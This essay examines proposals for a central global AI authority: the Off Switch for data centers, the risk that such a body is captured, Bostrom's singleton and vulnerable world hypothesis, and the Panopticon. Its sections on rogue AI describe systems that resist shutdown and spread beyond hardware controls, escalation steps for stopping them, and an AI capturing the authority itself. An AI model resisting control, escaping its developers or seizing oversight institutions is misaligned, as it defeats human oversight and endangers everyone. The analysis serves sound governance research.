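# Centralized Global AI Governance as a Safeguard or a Single Point of Capture

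## What a central AI authority would be, and what capturing it means

Centralized global AI governance is the idea that one institution should oversee advanced artificial intelligence worldwide. Proposals range from an agency of inspectors to a full world government. Supporters argue that nothing smaller could reliably stop a dangerous AI system, since a system that one country halts may keep running in another. Critics answer that the institution would itself be dangerous, because anyone who took it over could use its powers against everyone else.

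One such power is the ability to shut down any data center on Earth. Data centers are the large collections of networked servers on which companies train and run AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build this capability now, before they have agreed on whether to use it. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused mainly on the risk of human extinction from AI. They call the capability an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down sufficiently dangerous AI projects anywhere. If an AI system escaped its developers and began to spread, the holder of the switch could shut down the machines it ran on. The holder could also shut down the data centers of a competitor or a government it disliked, or every data center except its own.

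Barnett and Scher concede that the switch "would pose some risk of being abused for authoritarian ends", and they expect careful design and multilateral enforcement to reduce that risk. They also grade four possible futures on the risk of "bad lock-in", a harmful order that nobody can undo, such as a stable global dictatorship. The Off Switch gets a middling grade, the same as today's lightly regulated competition between companies. A race by the US government to build superintelligence gets a worse one. The Off Switch is the only one of the four that they grade as low risk for losing control of AI. Their case therefore rests on a comparison, and the grades are their own judgments. A reader who fears dictatorship more than they do could easily grade the futures differently.

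Nobody holds such a switch today, even within one country. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system. Locating the system might be hard, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Even less is in place internationally. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to set up a framework for managing AI risks by the following year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The UN bodies he described to the Security Council a day later cannot shut anything down. They are a forum that gives every country a voice and a scientific panel that gives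 all countries the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

### Rogue AI and compute

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and governments did not intend and resists their attempts to stop it. This resistance distinguishes it from a merely faulty system, which an operator can switch off. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes the same distinction between adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally works against human control, and accidental loss of control, which does not require a hostile system. Accidental loss can occur when many AI agents interact too fast for people to supervise, or when a society depends on AI so heavily that it can no longer agree to turn it off.

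Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidents and rogue AI. Accidents call for automatic circuit breakers, like the trading halts on stock exchanges. A rogue AI adapts to countermeasures, so people have to escalate the response by deliberate order. The lowest level is closer monitoring and isolation of the system. The next steps are shutting down networks and denying the system computing hardware. At the highest level, authorities would cut power and production and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. Somebody must have the right to give these orders, and the right to give the highest-level ones would be very useful to a captor.

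Compute is shorthand for the computing resources behind AI. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, includes hardware, software and infrastructure. Barnett and Scher use the word more narrowly, for specialised chips and the number of operations they perform. The chips and the data centers that house them are the physical part of compute, which is the part that matters for the question of a central authority.

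In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) regard compute as the main point at which governments can intervene. Frontier developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only some dozens of highly advanced factories make. Chips can be counted and unplugged, so they are much easier to police than research ideas. But this control works only while the AI stays on such hardware. Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether it is feasible to shut down a system that has spread across personal computers. The options they list for further study include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area.

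The preventive measures Barnett and colleagues propose include gathering AI chips into a small number of registered data centers, where officials can track and control them. This would make a rogue AI easier to stop, but it would also mean that anyone trying to capture the central authority had fewer places to seize. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that such measures greatly expand international authority over AI, but argue that waiting until dangerous systems are already in use would require far more intrusive ones.

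### From national rules to world government

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution houses the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues. It places existing fields along a spectrum, with trade near the centralised end under the World Trade Organization (WTO) and environmental policy far from it, split among hundreds of agreements that overlap and sometimes conflict. A strong central body can also exert power outside its own field. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have left out trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules.

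Cihon and colleagues mark no fixed steps on the spectrum, but the arrangements that people discuss for AI fall roughly into six.

At the decentralised end, each government regulates the developers on its own territory, and no outsider can order them to stop. International bodies may still set standards and share information. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work by scholars, some of whom expect AI governance to settle into this pattern of several overlapping institutions, which political scientists call a regime complex.

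A treaty with inspectors comes next. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and sets standards. It was founded in 1957 and strengthened by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes it as one of the most frequent examples in the literature on enforcing AI rules. Inspectors mainly supply information, and the response to any violation they find depends on what member states are willing to do. A common criticism of an "IAEA for AI" is that the IAEA itself has had trouble with enforcement.

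A joint authority is a body that several states run under an agreement, deals only with AI and can halt AI work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for one. Its Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China. The coalition they lead would ban the largest training runs, require approval for smaller ones and send inspectors to check the chips. Scher and colleagues admit that this "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the risk is smaller than on the present course. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, the United States and China also act to delay superintelligence until 2040.

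Governments might go further and build advanced AI only in one shared project. Writers often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a precedent for pooling research. Such a project poses a different danger from a joint authority that restrains other people's AI, because it would own the most capable systems itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists "internal power grabs" among the emergencies the project should have a plan for, alongside the theft of its models and threats of military action.

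The last two steps go beyond AI. A unified military command would give one body control of the forces needed to impose a halt on a state that refused it. Scher and colleagues already list disrupting forbidden AI development as a means of enforcement, so the question of who would use force arises well before this step. A world government would add general powers to tax, legislate and police.

The steps differ in how much power sits at the center, and a country could reach the most centralized one without any treaty. In one of Barnett and Scher's futures, the US government wins a race to superintelligence, suppresses competing projects and possibly forces other states into an international regime that it leads. "Central authority" here covers all of these cases and means any single body with effective power over AI development worldwide, however it gained that power.

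### Bostrom's singleton

Discussions of the far end of the spectrum use the term "singleton", which in set theory means a set with exactly one member. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, uses it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Bostrom's agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

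Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to threaten or thwart, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. His other examples have no ruler. If every advanced culture came to accept fundamentally the same values, those values and the people who held them would together count as the "agency". A moral code could also be a singleton if everyone obeyed it and it prescribed enough to coordinate behaviour across world society. A code that tells its followers to favour one another might spread that far, because outsiders gain by joining once enough people have adopted it and can check on one another.

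This is why "singleton" is a broader term than "world government". According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, a singleton requires humanity to "behave roughly like a coherent agent". Bostrom points out that even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Bostrom's later vulnerable world hypothesis is that some technologies will devastate civilization unless policing and global governance become far stronger, and it gives people a reason to want that ability.

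A singleton also need not be monolithic. It could contain many independent agents pursuing different goals, as a liberal democracy does, with the inhabitants or their representatives deciding what it should do. A superintelligent machine in the role might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise go unnoticed. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid as a large bureaucracy or as prone to expanding its own powers. This is a fair point, but variety among the people living under an authority does little to protect it from capture unless those people can check its power.

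Most proposals for AI ask for much less than a singleton. The council that Scher and colleagues propose would not tax anyone, and either of its two founding members could presumably destroy it by withdrawing. The definition still matters for capture because a singleton's first power is to defeat every threat to its supremacy, which makes it safe from conquest by outsiders. Outsiders could take over an authority that has formidable powers but cannot yet defend itself against every rival. Insiders could seize even a full singleton and leave its supremacy intact, as in a palace coup. In either case, the power to prevent threats would then protect whoever had seized the authority. Bostrom thinks that a singleton, once formed, might stay stable forever.

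### Capture, corruption and failure

Suppose a joint authority has inspectors in every large data center and can order any center to close, and a rogue AI is running in one of the centers. The authority can go wrong in three ways, which call for different precautions.

A central authority may fail to act, or act without effect. Its inspectors may misread the signs, its council may not agree, or an order to cut power may fail because backup generators start. In these cases of plain failure, the harm comes from whatever the authority should have stopped. Cihon and colleagues give a slow-moving example from the International Labour Organization, which had great difficulty in the 1990s reforming how it made rules. They add that an ineffective central body can itself do damage, since it may block better efforts.

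Corruption distorts the authority's decisions while its officers stay in place. The company that owns the data center might persuade or pay an official to certify it as safe. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. Like most of the literature, they call this regulatory capture, but under the distinction drawn here it is corruption, because the organization's own officials remained in control. They argue that a central body makes such influence easier because lobbyists have only one place to go. But they also note that when many parallel bodies share the work, only powerful actors can afford to send people to every meeting.

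Capture in the strict sense means that someone else gains control of the authority and can direct its decisions or machinery to their own ends. The captor might leave the rogue AI running and close every other data center. Corruption gradually becomes capture as more of the authority's decisions serve the outsider. A reasonable test is whether the people to whom the authority answers could still overrule or dismiss its officers.

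A single point of failure is a part whose failure brings down a whole system, and engineers usually guard against it by adding a spare. A single point of capture is a worse problem for a central authority. A spare does not help against capture, because the captured authority still works and may be strong enough to disable the spare.

Several kinds of actor could capture the authority. Its own rulers might stop answering to the states that appointed them. A faction, such as a group of officers or a political movement, might take over from within. A foreign state might gain control through pressure or infiltration, though here it is hard to distinguish capture from design. Cihon and colleagues observe that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had express American support and may simply have institutionalized American power. Countries outside a US-China council could suspect from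 the start that it similarly served its members' power. An AI might also capture the authority. Barnett and colleagues suggest using AI systems as automated auditors of AI development, which would put the kind of software the authority exists to control inside the authority.

### The two questions in dispute

People who accept all of this still disagree about whether to build a central authority, and their disagreement turns on two questions.

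The case for a central AI authority depends partly on whether many independent defenders would succeed where a single authority might fail. This alternative, called distributed defence, builds protection into many separately controlled places, such as national agencies, companies and the operators of power grids and networks. If that would be enough to stop a rogue AI, a central authority adds a risk of capture for little gain. But if one undefended place is enough for a catastrophe, a world without a central authority may be more dangerous.

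The other question is whether an authority can divide its power among several parties without losing the ability to act. For example, a rule might require five governments to consent before anyone closes a data center. Someone trying to capture the authority would then have to win over all five, but so would an honest official trying to stop a rogue AI that is already copying itself.

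## The vulnerable world argument for global surveillance and governance

Both questions matter much only if some danger is grave enough to call for a central authority. The best-known argument that such a danger may exist is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which concerns technology in general and mentions AI only in passing. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* finds an early version of the worry in the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech to the House of Lords. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Russell asked whether a scientific society could go on existing or would inevitably destroy itself.

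### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back in the urn, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

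Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to show what he means by luck. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have the weapons. He imagines a world with different physics, where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

In this "easy nukes" history, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tries to keep the discovery secret. He cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the US government bans physics research, thousands of expelled students and professors wonder why, and some of them work out the danger. Scientists abroad make the discovery independently. Governments can try to confiscate glass and batteries, but there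 are too many of both. In Bostrom's optimistic version, bombs destroy many cities and the survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can put a bomb together.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, makes the example seem less far-fetched by calculating that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. Energy is therefore not what makes nuclear weapons expensive, and the world's safety depends on the lack of any easy way to make the material for them.

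### The hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This condition is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

- **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
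- **Limited capacity for global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems, particularly when vital national interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by 15 per cent or less. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the default outcome would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections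 to mass surveillance or a world government.

His argument then has four premises:

1. Technological development will continue.
2. In a semi-anarchic world, it will eventually make devastation extremely likely.
3. Steering technology, changing people's motives and adopting targeted safeguards would each protect against only some of the dangers.
4. Extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance would together protect against most of them.

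There is therefore a reason to develop both capacities, and Bostrom says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves that probability open but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who does the damage and why. "Easy nukes" is a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly use it. The more damage a technology does per incident, the harder it can be to use and still create a Type-1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years.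 Civilization could also be devastated by hundreds of people who each destroyed a city without coordinating. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would mean over 8,000 people today.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors with ordinary motives have strong incentives to do something terrible, such as launch a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, missile submarines helped assure each superpower that it could retaliate, which made attacking first less attractive. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have survived while the other was destroyed, and fear of being attacked first could have been enough to start a war.

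Type 2b covers cases where many people each do slight damage. Bostrom says that if the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the world might have faced 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3, even though each driver and factory owner would have contributed almost nothing.

Type 0 is an accident. In 1954 American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, puts the excess alone at about 600 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had also calculated whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and they correctly concluded that it could not.

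Bostrom reserves Type 0 for bad luck, where even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead. If the physicists had known of a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and gone ahead because they feared Germany would build the bomb first, he would have called it Type 2a. His clearer example of Type 0 is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into "strange matter".

### Where AI fits

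Bostrom classifies a race to build superintelligence as Type 2a in one of his notes. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a competitor willing to take greater risks. Nobody in this race wants a catastrophe, and only a few organizations can cause one.

Widely available dangerous AI is harder to classify because its type depends on how the harm comes about. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon is plainly Type 1. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), for example, describes how AI and cheaper gene synthesis could enable small groups or even individuals to make devastating bioweapons. But Barnett and Scher worry about AI spreading to "rogue or incautious actors", and incautious people do not belong to the apocalyptic residual.

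In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Asya Bergal (2020) discusses a scenario of this second kind involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs well across as wide a range of tasks as humans do. Very many people become able to build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe version. Bergal thinks this is particularly likely if safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, progress depends more on software than on compute, individuals' compute grows quickly, and organizations cannot keep their software secret for long. Bergal has the impression that people pay more attention to arms races among a few developers.

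This scenario resembles Type 1 because the dangerous capability is widespread, and Type 2a because ordinary incentives lead people to use it. The risk depends heavily on how many people are involved. If each of *n* developers has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 1 per cent, the risk is about 5 per cent with five developers and above 99.99 per cent with a thousand. The scenario therefore belongs with Type 1 for practical purposes, since one failure anywhere is enough. It is arguably worse than Type 1, because careless people are much more common than people who want to cause mass destruction.

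AI could also produce the other two types. Gruetzemacher's example of a society too dependent on AI to turn it off would be Type 2b. If all the world's governments jointly approved an AI system after careful testing, and the tests were wrong, that would be Type 0. A central authority offers no protection in this last case and could make things worse by approving the system for everyone at once.

### Why other remedies fall short

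Giving up technology altogether would require stopping invention everywhere, which Bostrom considers unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself. He favours "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, it helps if vaccines come before engineered viruses. But this mostly gives people more time to prepare, and it does not help when a weapon has a permanent advantage over any defence.

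Changing people's motives could help a great deal with Type-2a vulnerabilities if a few powerful states came to feel about each other the way Finland and Sweden do, but it would do little about Type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilization. One person would be enough if each could kill everybody, but thousands might be needed if each could kill a million. If the possible numbers span four orders of magnitude, each equally likely, halving the residual moves it only 0.3 of an order, or about 7.5 per cent of the range.

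For Type 2b, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small fraction of their income but devastates civilization if half of humanity takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 per cent to tempt that many, the change would prevent disaster only if the actual saving fell between those two figures.

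Targeted safeguards also have gaps. Censorship fails when others rediscover the idea, restricting materials fails when the ingredients are already everywhere, and deterrence fails against people who do not care what happens to them. Bostrom still thinks it may be prudent to start with targeted measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies synthesize DNA for everyone else. But he argues that they cover only particular dangers, and he is looking for a general capacity that would also work against unforeseen ones. The distinction matters for AI because people have already foreseen that danger.

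### Preventive policing and the High-tech Panopticon

Preventive policing is mainly a remedy for Type 1. If a single person can destroy a city and does not fear punishment, the police have to catch them while they are still preparing. Type 2b rarely needs this, because polluters do their damage slowly and states can fine them afterwards. An exception would be an invention that made organized crime far more damaging. For Type 2a, domestic surveillance may even be harmful, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their citizens.

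Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how intensive surveillance could become. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can ask for an explanation or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human overseers monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how people could misuse such a system.

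Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Whether this is right depends on how one measures GDP. Monitoring the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates, which was roughly $87 trillion. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP was over $130 trillion, and the share falls to about 0.8 per cent.

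So the claim was true at purchasing power parity and slightly too low at market rates. Market rates are better for estimating the cost of cameras and chips, which countries buy at world prices, and purchasing power parity is better for local wages. After the growth and inflation since then, an unchanged US$140 would be close to 1 per cent of world output even at market rates. A bigger problem is that US$140 is only an assumption about how far costs might fall. It would also be 14 per cent of output in a country with a GDP of US$1,000 per person, and a system that has to cover everyone cannot leave such countries out.

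The system would also make mistakes. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, the system would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000 to stay within that ratio. At that rate, it would still imprison about 800,000 innocent people worldwide.

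### Global governance and the benefits of a singleton

A Type-2a vulnerability needs global governance because the dangerous actors are states or organizations of similar power. An effective global institution could order every state to dismantle the weapons and send inspectors to check, or keep its own arsenal to use against anyone who cheated. It could also make every state cut its emissions in a Type-2b case.

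Some Type-1 dangers need both remedies. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one country without adequate policing would endanger everybody, and somebody would have to compel it to act. Bostrom compares such a country, even one that refused surveillance out of respect for its citizens' privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

Neither remedy helps much with Type 0 vulnerabilities. Greater caution might help, if the cautious actor can also keep others from rushing ahead. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that leaders with surveillance powers might be either more or less prone to foolish decisions of this kind.

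His argument also leaves largely open who should govern. He writes that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, it would theoretically be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers this one of two ways explosive growth could lead to a global government, along with an agreement among major powers. It also warns that such a government's constitution could last for an extremely long time.

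Bostrom had already argued in 2005 that a singleton could bring benefits beyond preventing devastation. It could end arms races, which are costly even without war, and prevent a race to colonize space that would use up resources everyone might have shared. It could stop one state or group from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. It could also steer humanity away from forms of evolutionary competition that have terrible outcomes.

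All of these are coordination problems that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. But the benefits of a singleton depend on it being what Bostrom calls "of a good type". For example, a group with a technological lead might itself become a singleton. Bostrom argues that a singleton created in advance could have shared the benefits more fairly.

### Why build it before the danger is visible

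Bostrom doubts that waiting until a black ball appears would work. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real possibility. They could have reduced the risk substantially by getting rid of most of their weapons, which would also have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but several decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Negotiations take years, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind.

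A black ball technology might leave only hours or days to respond. In Bostrom's example, a laboratory publishes a paper and a blogger then explains how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. A global surveillance system would take many years to build, so it would have to be in place before the discovery.

Bostrom suggests that governments could build the surveillance system early and leave most of it switched off. The case for Barnett and Scher's Off Switch has the same structure. Bostrom admits that his proposal means "developing a system for turnkey totalitarianism", although he hopes that technical safeguards could require several independent parties to approve its use. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one begun in a panic. That is possible, but a government in a panic could also seize a system that had already been built.

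### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom offers a reason in favour of surveillance and global governance, but says explicitly that he does not judge whether they would be desirable overall. He says almost nothing about their downsides, which he considers already well known. One short passage mentions despotism, conformity and the danger that a captured world government would be a single point of failure. Critics often treat the Panopticon as a recommendation, and Bostrom is partly responsible for this misreading. In the policy summary at the start of his article, he writes that a general capacity to deal with certain black balls would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and a hurried reader could easily miss the condition.

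In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) objects to leaving out the downsides of strong governance. He agrees that the existing literature covers many of them, but argues that if Bostrom looks for unappreciated benefits, somebody should look equally hard for unappreciated downsides. This seems right, because a sound argument for a policy can still be a poor guide to whether to adopt it until someone has estimated the policy's downsides.

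### Is there a black ball?

The second premise is the hardest to test. Hanson has never seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors, because the most lethal weapons need large support teams.

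The best reply is that we would expect a flat trend until someone draws a black ball. In the "easy nukes" history, the data for 1932 would have looked reassuring. Hanson's point still counts against the claim that the danger is already rising. It also leaves little direct evidence for the hypothesis, and Nielsen concedes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual sense, because it is about all possible future technologies.

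Humanity has survived all its inventions so far, but this record is weaker evidence of future safety than it seems. Suppose that people have made 500 million inventions and none was a black ball, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A standard statistical rule then gives 95 per cent confidence that the chance per invention is below 3 in 500 million. But at that upper limit, the next 500 million inventions would have about a 95 per cent chance of including a black ball. The record is also biased, because if an earlier invention had destroyed civilization, nobody would be here to count inventions.

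That leaves judgments of plausibility, which Nielsen thinks depend heavily on a person's training. Physicists and chemists have often seen simple rules produce something shocking. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and would find the idea absurd until they understood some chemistry. Then one of them could set the whole surface alight with a spark and a little oxygen. Nielsen says he has made only basic checks of the chemistry. He contrasts the vulnerable world with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and notes that most people assume a friendly world without arguing for it. His example shows that a vulnerable world is possible, but not how likely ours is to be one.

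Hanson also cites a legal maxim, "bad cases make bad law". It may be very hard to weigh an unlikely catastrophe that more government would prevent against an unlikely one that it would cause. Bostrom can answer that his reason for stronger global governance gets stronger or weaker with the probability of the vulnerable world hypothesis. This helps only if somebody can estimate both that probability and the probability of a global tyranny.

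### Would defences or better maps be enough?

Another objection is that technology also produces defenses, so whether a technology is a black ball depends on what else exists at the time. Cheap vaccines and protective equipment could make an engineered virus survivable without mass surveillance, and faster progress might bring them sooner. Nielsen makes the related point that fire is much less dangerous in a society with fire-resistant materials and fire brigades.

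Defenders of the hypothesis reply that inventing a vaccine is different from giving it to eight billion people, and that a defence may have to work everywhere because an attacker may need to succeed only once. They can also say that if vaccines were enough, the virus was never a Type-1 vulnerability. This is true by definition, but it makes the hypothesis less informative, because the dispute is then over whether any technology will defeat every affordable defence. The case for Vitalik Buterin's programme of defensive technology depends on the same question.

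In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, proposes mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, like the technology trees in strategy games. People could then identify the catastrophic technologies, or "black balls", in advance and avoid developing them. He compares the map to a mechanic's mental picture of a car, which is far simpler than the full list of parts but good enough for repairs.

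Bostrom partly anticipates this when he says that the balls may have textures that hint at their colour, meaning that a technology may show signs of danger before anyone invents it. But a map of which weapons are easy to make would itself be dangerous, because it would help what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Nielsen warns that merely naming a recipe for such a weapon can be nearly enough to bring it about.

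### Who would want devastation?

Very few people want to end civilization. Many terrorists have goals that destroying the world would not serve, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. Members of doomsday cults are rarer and perhaps less competent. But Bostrom points out that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Competence also stops mattering if a destructive technology is easy enough to use.

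Ćirković argues that surveillance could increase the number of such people. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which creeping totalitarianism radicalizes more people, who then make the world more vulnerable. He recommends deradicalization and limits on totalitarian movements.

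A novel is weak evidence for how common such radicalization is. If halving the residual reduces Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, as Bostrom suggests, doubling it should increase the risk by about as much. Radicalization would therefore have to be very widespread to outweigh the benefit of effective surveillance. It would matter more if the surveillance had gaps, or if some of the radicalized people worked for the system. Ćirković himself defends Bostrom against the charge of promoting totalitarianism, arguing that the measures Bostrom discusses are proportionate to the threat. He says something like the Panopticon could be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

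### Would the authority do its job?

A more practical objection to the fourth premise is that governments with the power to solve a problem often make it worse, as when they subsidize fossil fuels or wasteful farming. Bostrom writes that once effective global governance exists, the solution to a Type-2a problem "becomes trivial", because the authority prohibits the destructive use. But a world government might also suppress useful inventions that threatened its position, and might develop black balls of its own to stay in power.

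One defence of Bostrom is that the word "effective" excludes a government that misuses its power, but this protects the argument only by assuming that the authority is a good one. Another is that an imperfect authority could still be better than none, but showing this would require a comparison that he does not attempt. In a note, he does consider regimes that devastate civilization by killing their own populations. Today such killing would usually cause revolts and wreck the economy, but an AI police force and robot workers could remove both restraints. He thinks the same technologies would often weaken a ruler's incentive to kill as well, since the ruler could stay in power without killing and would have plenty of wealth to share.

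Nielsen wonders whether surveillance could be made safe for liberty. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. He therefore proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees for privacy and freedom, but admits he has no design for it. He remains extremely hesitant about Bostrom's version and suspects there are other solutions.

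### From human wrongdoers to rogue AI

Bostrom's case for watching everyone depends on a few people wanting to cause destruction and having to do visible things to bring it about. A rogue AI has aims of its own, so it does not need a human who wants devastation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability" that requires no wrongdoer, only a sufficiently capable AI that has, or could get, enough access and resources to cause a loss of control once some catalyst occurs.

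The *Playbook*'s conclusion resembles Bostrom's in form, but its remedy is different. It argues that society is unlikely to avoid the state of vulnerability, given economic and strategic pressures, and that it will be hard or impossible to tell in advance which systems are too dangerous to deploy. It therefore recommends several layers of safeguards and oversight that constrain the AI for as long as it is in service. Unlike Bostrom's freedom tags, which apply to people, these safeguards apply to AI systems.

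The argument for global governance applies well to AI, because a race between developers is a coordination problem whether the disaster comes from a bomb or a machine. Preventive policing applies only in part. A freedom tag, a wearable surveillance device, could show what a programmer types, and so might stop someone from building a dangerous system. But once the system is running by itself in a data center, there is no wearer to watch or arrest.

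Bostrom's own tests of whether surveillance is feasible suggest much narrower monitoring than the Panopticon. He asks how long the preparations take, how observable they are and whether they can be distinguished from permitted activities. As long as frontier AI depends on specialised chips, inspectors can find the preparations by watching chips and data centers, and can leave the rest of the population alone. This approach would stop working if Bergal's conditions held and individuals could build dangerous AI on their own computers. Governments would then face something close to "easy nukes", except that people would need ordinary programming rather than glass and batteries.

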